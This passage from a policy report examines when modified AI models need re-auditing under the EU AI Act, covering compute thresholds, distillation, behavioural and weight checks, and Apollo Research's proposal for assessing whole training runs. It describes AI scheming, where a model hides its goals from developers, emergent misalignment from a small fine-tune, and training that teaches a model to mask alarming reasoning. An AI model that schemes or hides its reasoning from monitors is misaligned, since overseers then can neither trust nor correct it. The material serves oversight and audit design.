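where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly 800,000 times below the threshold, so the 30% error that the guidelines allow in such estimates makes no difference. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens.

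Training on a dataset like the one that first produced emergent misalignment would fall even further below it. If the dataset's 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, training this model on them once would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If a modifier does not know how much computation went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

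The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the compute threshold. That threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write documentation and notify regulators, since it spares thousands of small developers. But the amount of computation used in a modification is a very poor guide to whether an audit still applies.

It's also unclear how strictly the one-third figure limits the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the condition for becoming a provider, whereas the guidelines call it indicative and require case-by-case assessment. A small fine-tune that removed a very capable model's safeguards could significantly change its systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that whoever did it had become a provider. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, says that a company avoids these duties if its fine-tuning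 both is well below the threshold and has no material effect on the model's generality, capabilities or risk. That seems the safer reading for companies. None of these documents is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The rule doesn't suit merging and distillation well. Averaging two models takes almost no computation, but the guidelines count the computation used to train both towards the merged model's total. For distillation, they exclude the computation used to train the teacher model but include the computation used to generate any training answers that aren't publicly accessible.

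Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion weights writes a trillion tokens of private training data for a student model with 8 billion. Generating the data takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, and training the student takes about 5 × 10²². The total is less than a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes systemic risk, even if the student has learned much of what makes the teacher dangerous. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk.

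Separate rules apply to systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that anyone who makes a system high-risk by modifying it may become its new provider. The law also gives some companies a reason to avoid updates. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and will generally cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly.

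### When to examine a model again

A regulator or provider could use one of several rules to decide when a changed model needs another audit. The insecure-code fine-tune is a useful test case for these rules because it was a small update with serious effects.

| When to examine the model again | Would the insecure-code update trigger it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At every release | Yes | Full audits would be too slow and expensive for frequent updates |
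| When an update exceeds a compute threshold | No | Computation says little about what the model learned |
| When the weights change too much or in a suspicious direction | Perhaps | Size is a weak signal, and direction requires good reference models |
| When behaviour changes | Yes, if the tests cover subjects other than code | Tests miss behaviour with an unknown trigger |
| When an update falls outside a plan approved in advance | Yes, if the plan excludes such data or requires broad tests | Someone has to anticipate what could go wrong |

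With a threshold for weight change, auditors don't have to guess which prompts to try. But neither the size of ΔW nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov drift test is a good guide to whether a change is harmful, so a score such as TRACE would be a better choice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software in advance, through what it calls predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy stays above a stated level.

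This works well when the software has one task and a clear measure of success. A language model has neither, and emergent misalignment shows that an update can cause harm on subjects unrelated to it. A plan for a language model would therefore need to require tests on unrelated subjects after every change, perhaps with a benchmark like EMERGE. It could also list the permitted sources of training data and set a limit on a weight measurement.

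It is probably most practical to run quick checks at every release and a full audit when one of them raises concern. The hash shows whether the weights have changed at all. If they have, the provider can run a broad set of behavioural tests and measure the difference from the last audited checkpoint. If a provider releases 50 updates a year and these checks together have a false positive rate of 2%, it should expect about one unnecessary audit a year, which seems manageable. An update that passes could still contain a hidden problem, so the provider should also schedule full audits at regular intervals.

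### Who can repeat the audit

Many providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the resulting weights. The customer and any outside auditor it hires can test the model's behaviour but can't measure ΔW. Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can repeat a weight audit.

The provider also has a good reason to measure the weights of its customers' fine-tuned models. Emergent misalignment can result from data in which every example looks innocent, so checking the uploaded examples isn't enough. Measuring the weights tests what the model learned from all of them together. The provider already has the base model and can reuse one set of reference models for all customers who start from it. But with 10,000 customer fine-tunes a month and a false positive rate of 2%, it would have about 200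 false alarms to investigate.

EU law doesn't make it entirely clear who is responsible for these models. The guidelines suggest that whether the provider or the customer counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights, which here is usually the provider. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under newer guidance from the AI Office, the level of modification and who operationally controls the resulting system also matter. A customer who chooses the data and runs the service has some control too.

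With open weights, anyone who downloads a modified model can measure it, and can compute the weight change ΔW if they can identify the base model. But the original provider doesn't know who has modified its model and can't recall the copies. The company that installs the modified version is often in the best position to audit it, or to insist that the supplier does.

Before releasing open weights, the provider can at least estimate the worst that others could do by fine-tuning them. Outsiders may struggle to repeat this work. OpenAI says it asked outside assessors to review the methods and evidence from one set of large-scale worst-case experiments instead of running their own experiments. Its reason was that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. A review can find mistakes in the reasoning, but it depends on the provider's account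 of what happened.

### Assessing the whole training run

A provider changes a model many times before release, and problems that appear during this process may no longer be visible in the final model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside assessors examine all the training that follows a model's initial training. The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers.

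Apollo argues that a final checkpoint can hide scheming only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might be clumsier or easier to understand. If signs of scheming rise during training and then disappear, training may have removed the tendency or only taught the model to hide it. Someone who tests only the final checkpoint wouldn't see this change and so wouldn't know to investigate it.

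The proposal has three parts, which require increasingly sensitive information in some cases:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run the assessor's tests itself, or let the assessor query the checkpoints and follow up on surprising answers.
- **Data inspections** examine the training examples, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks.
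- **Process reviews** examine how the developer responded to warning signs, such as by returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding new training data.

Data inspections can show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, which checkpoint evaluations can't. A model that schemes only in an artificial test is less worrying than one that repeatedly earned rewards for scheming. The cause also matters because a developer can remove one faulty dataset fairly easily, but would find it much harder to correct a slight pressure towards scheming across hundreds of training tasks.

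Process reviews address a problem that builds up through reasonable decisions. A developer who notices alarming statements in a model's written reasoning might add training examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that doesn't cause alarm, whatever the model is going to do. Selecting a model by repeatedly testing it against a detector creates the same problem. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable.

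To allow this, a developer would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from what a person could pass on in a few sentences, such as a new training method. Limits on outgoing data can protect only the first kind. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The assessment can run while training continues, so it needn't delay a release.

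Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. It also concedes that assessors have never seen a real case of scheming emerge and can't be sure how to test for it. But scheming isn't the only reason to examine earlier checkpoints, since a provider could also introduce emergent misalignment with one dataset and hide it with the next.

The proposal doesn't include weight measurements, but comparing the weights of successive checkpoints could help an assessor choose which training data to inspect. The developer could also send the assessor the hash of each checkpoint as soon as it was saved, so that the assessor could check that the versions it later received came from the original run. A developer could still hide an embarrassing branch by never reporting its hash.
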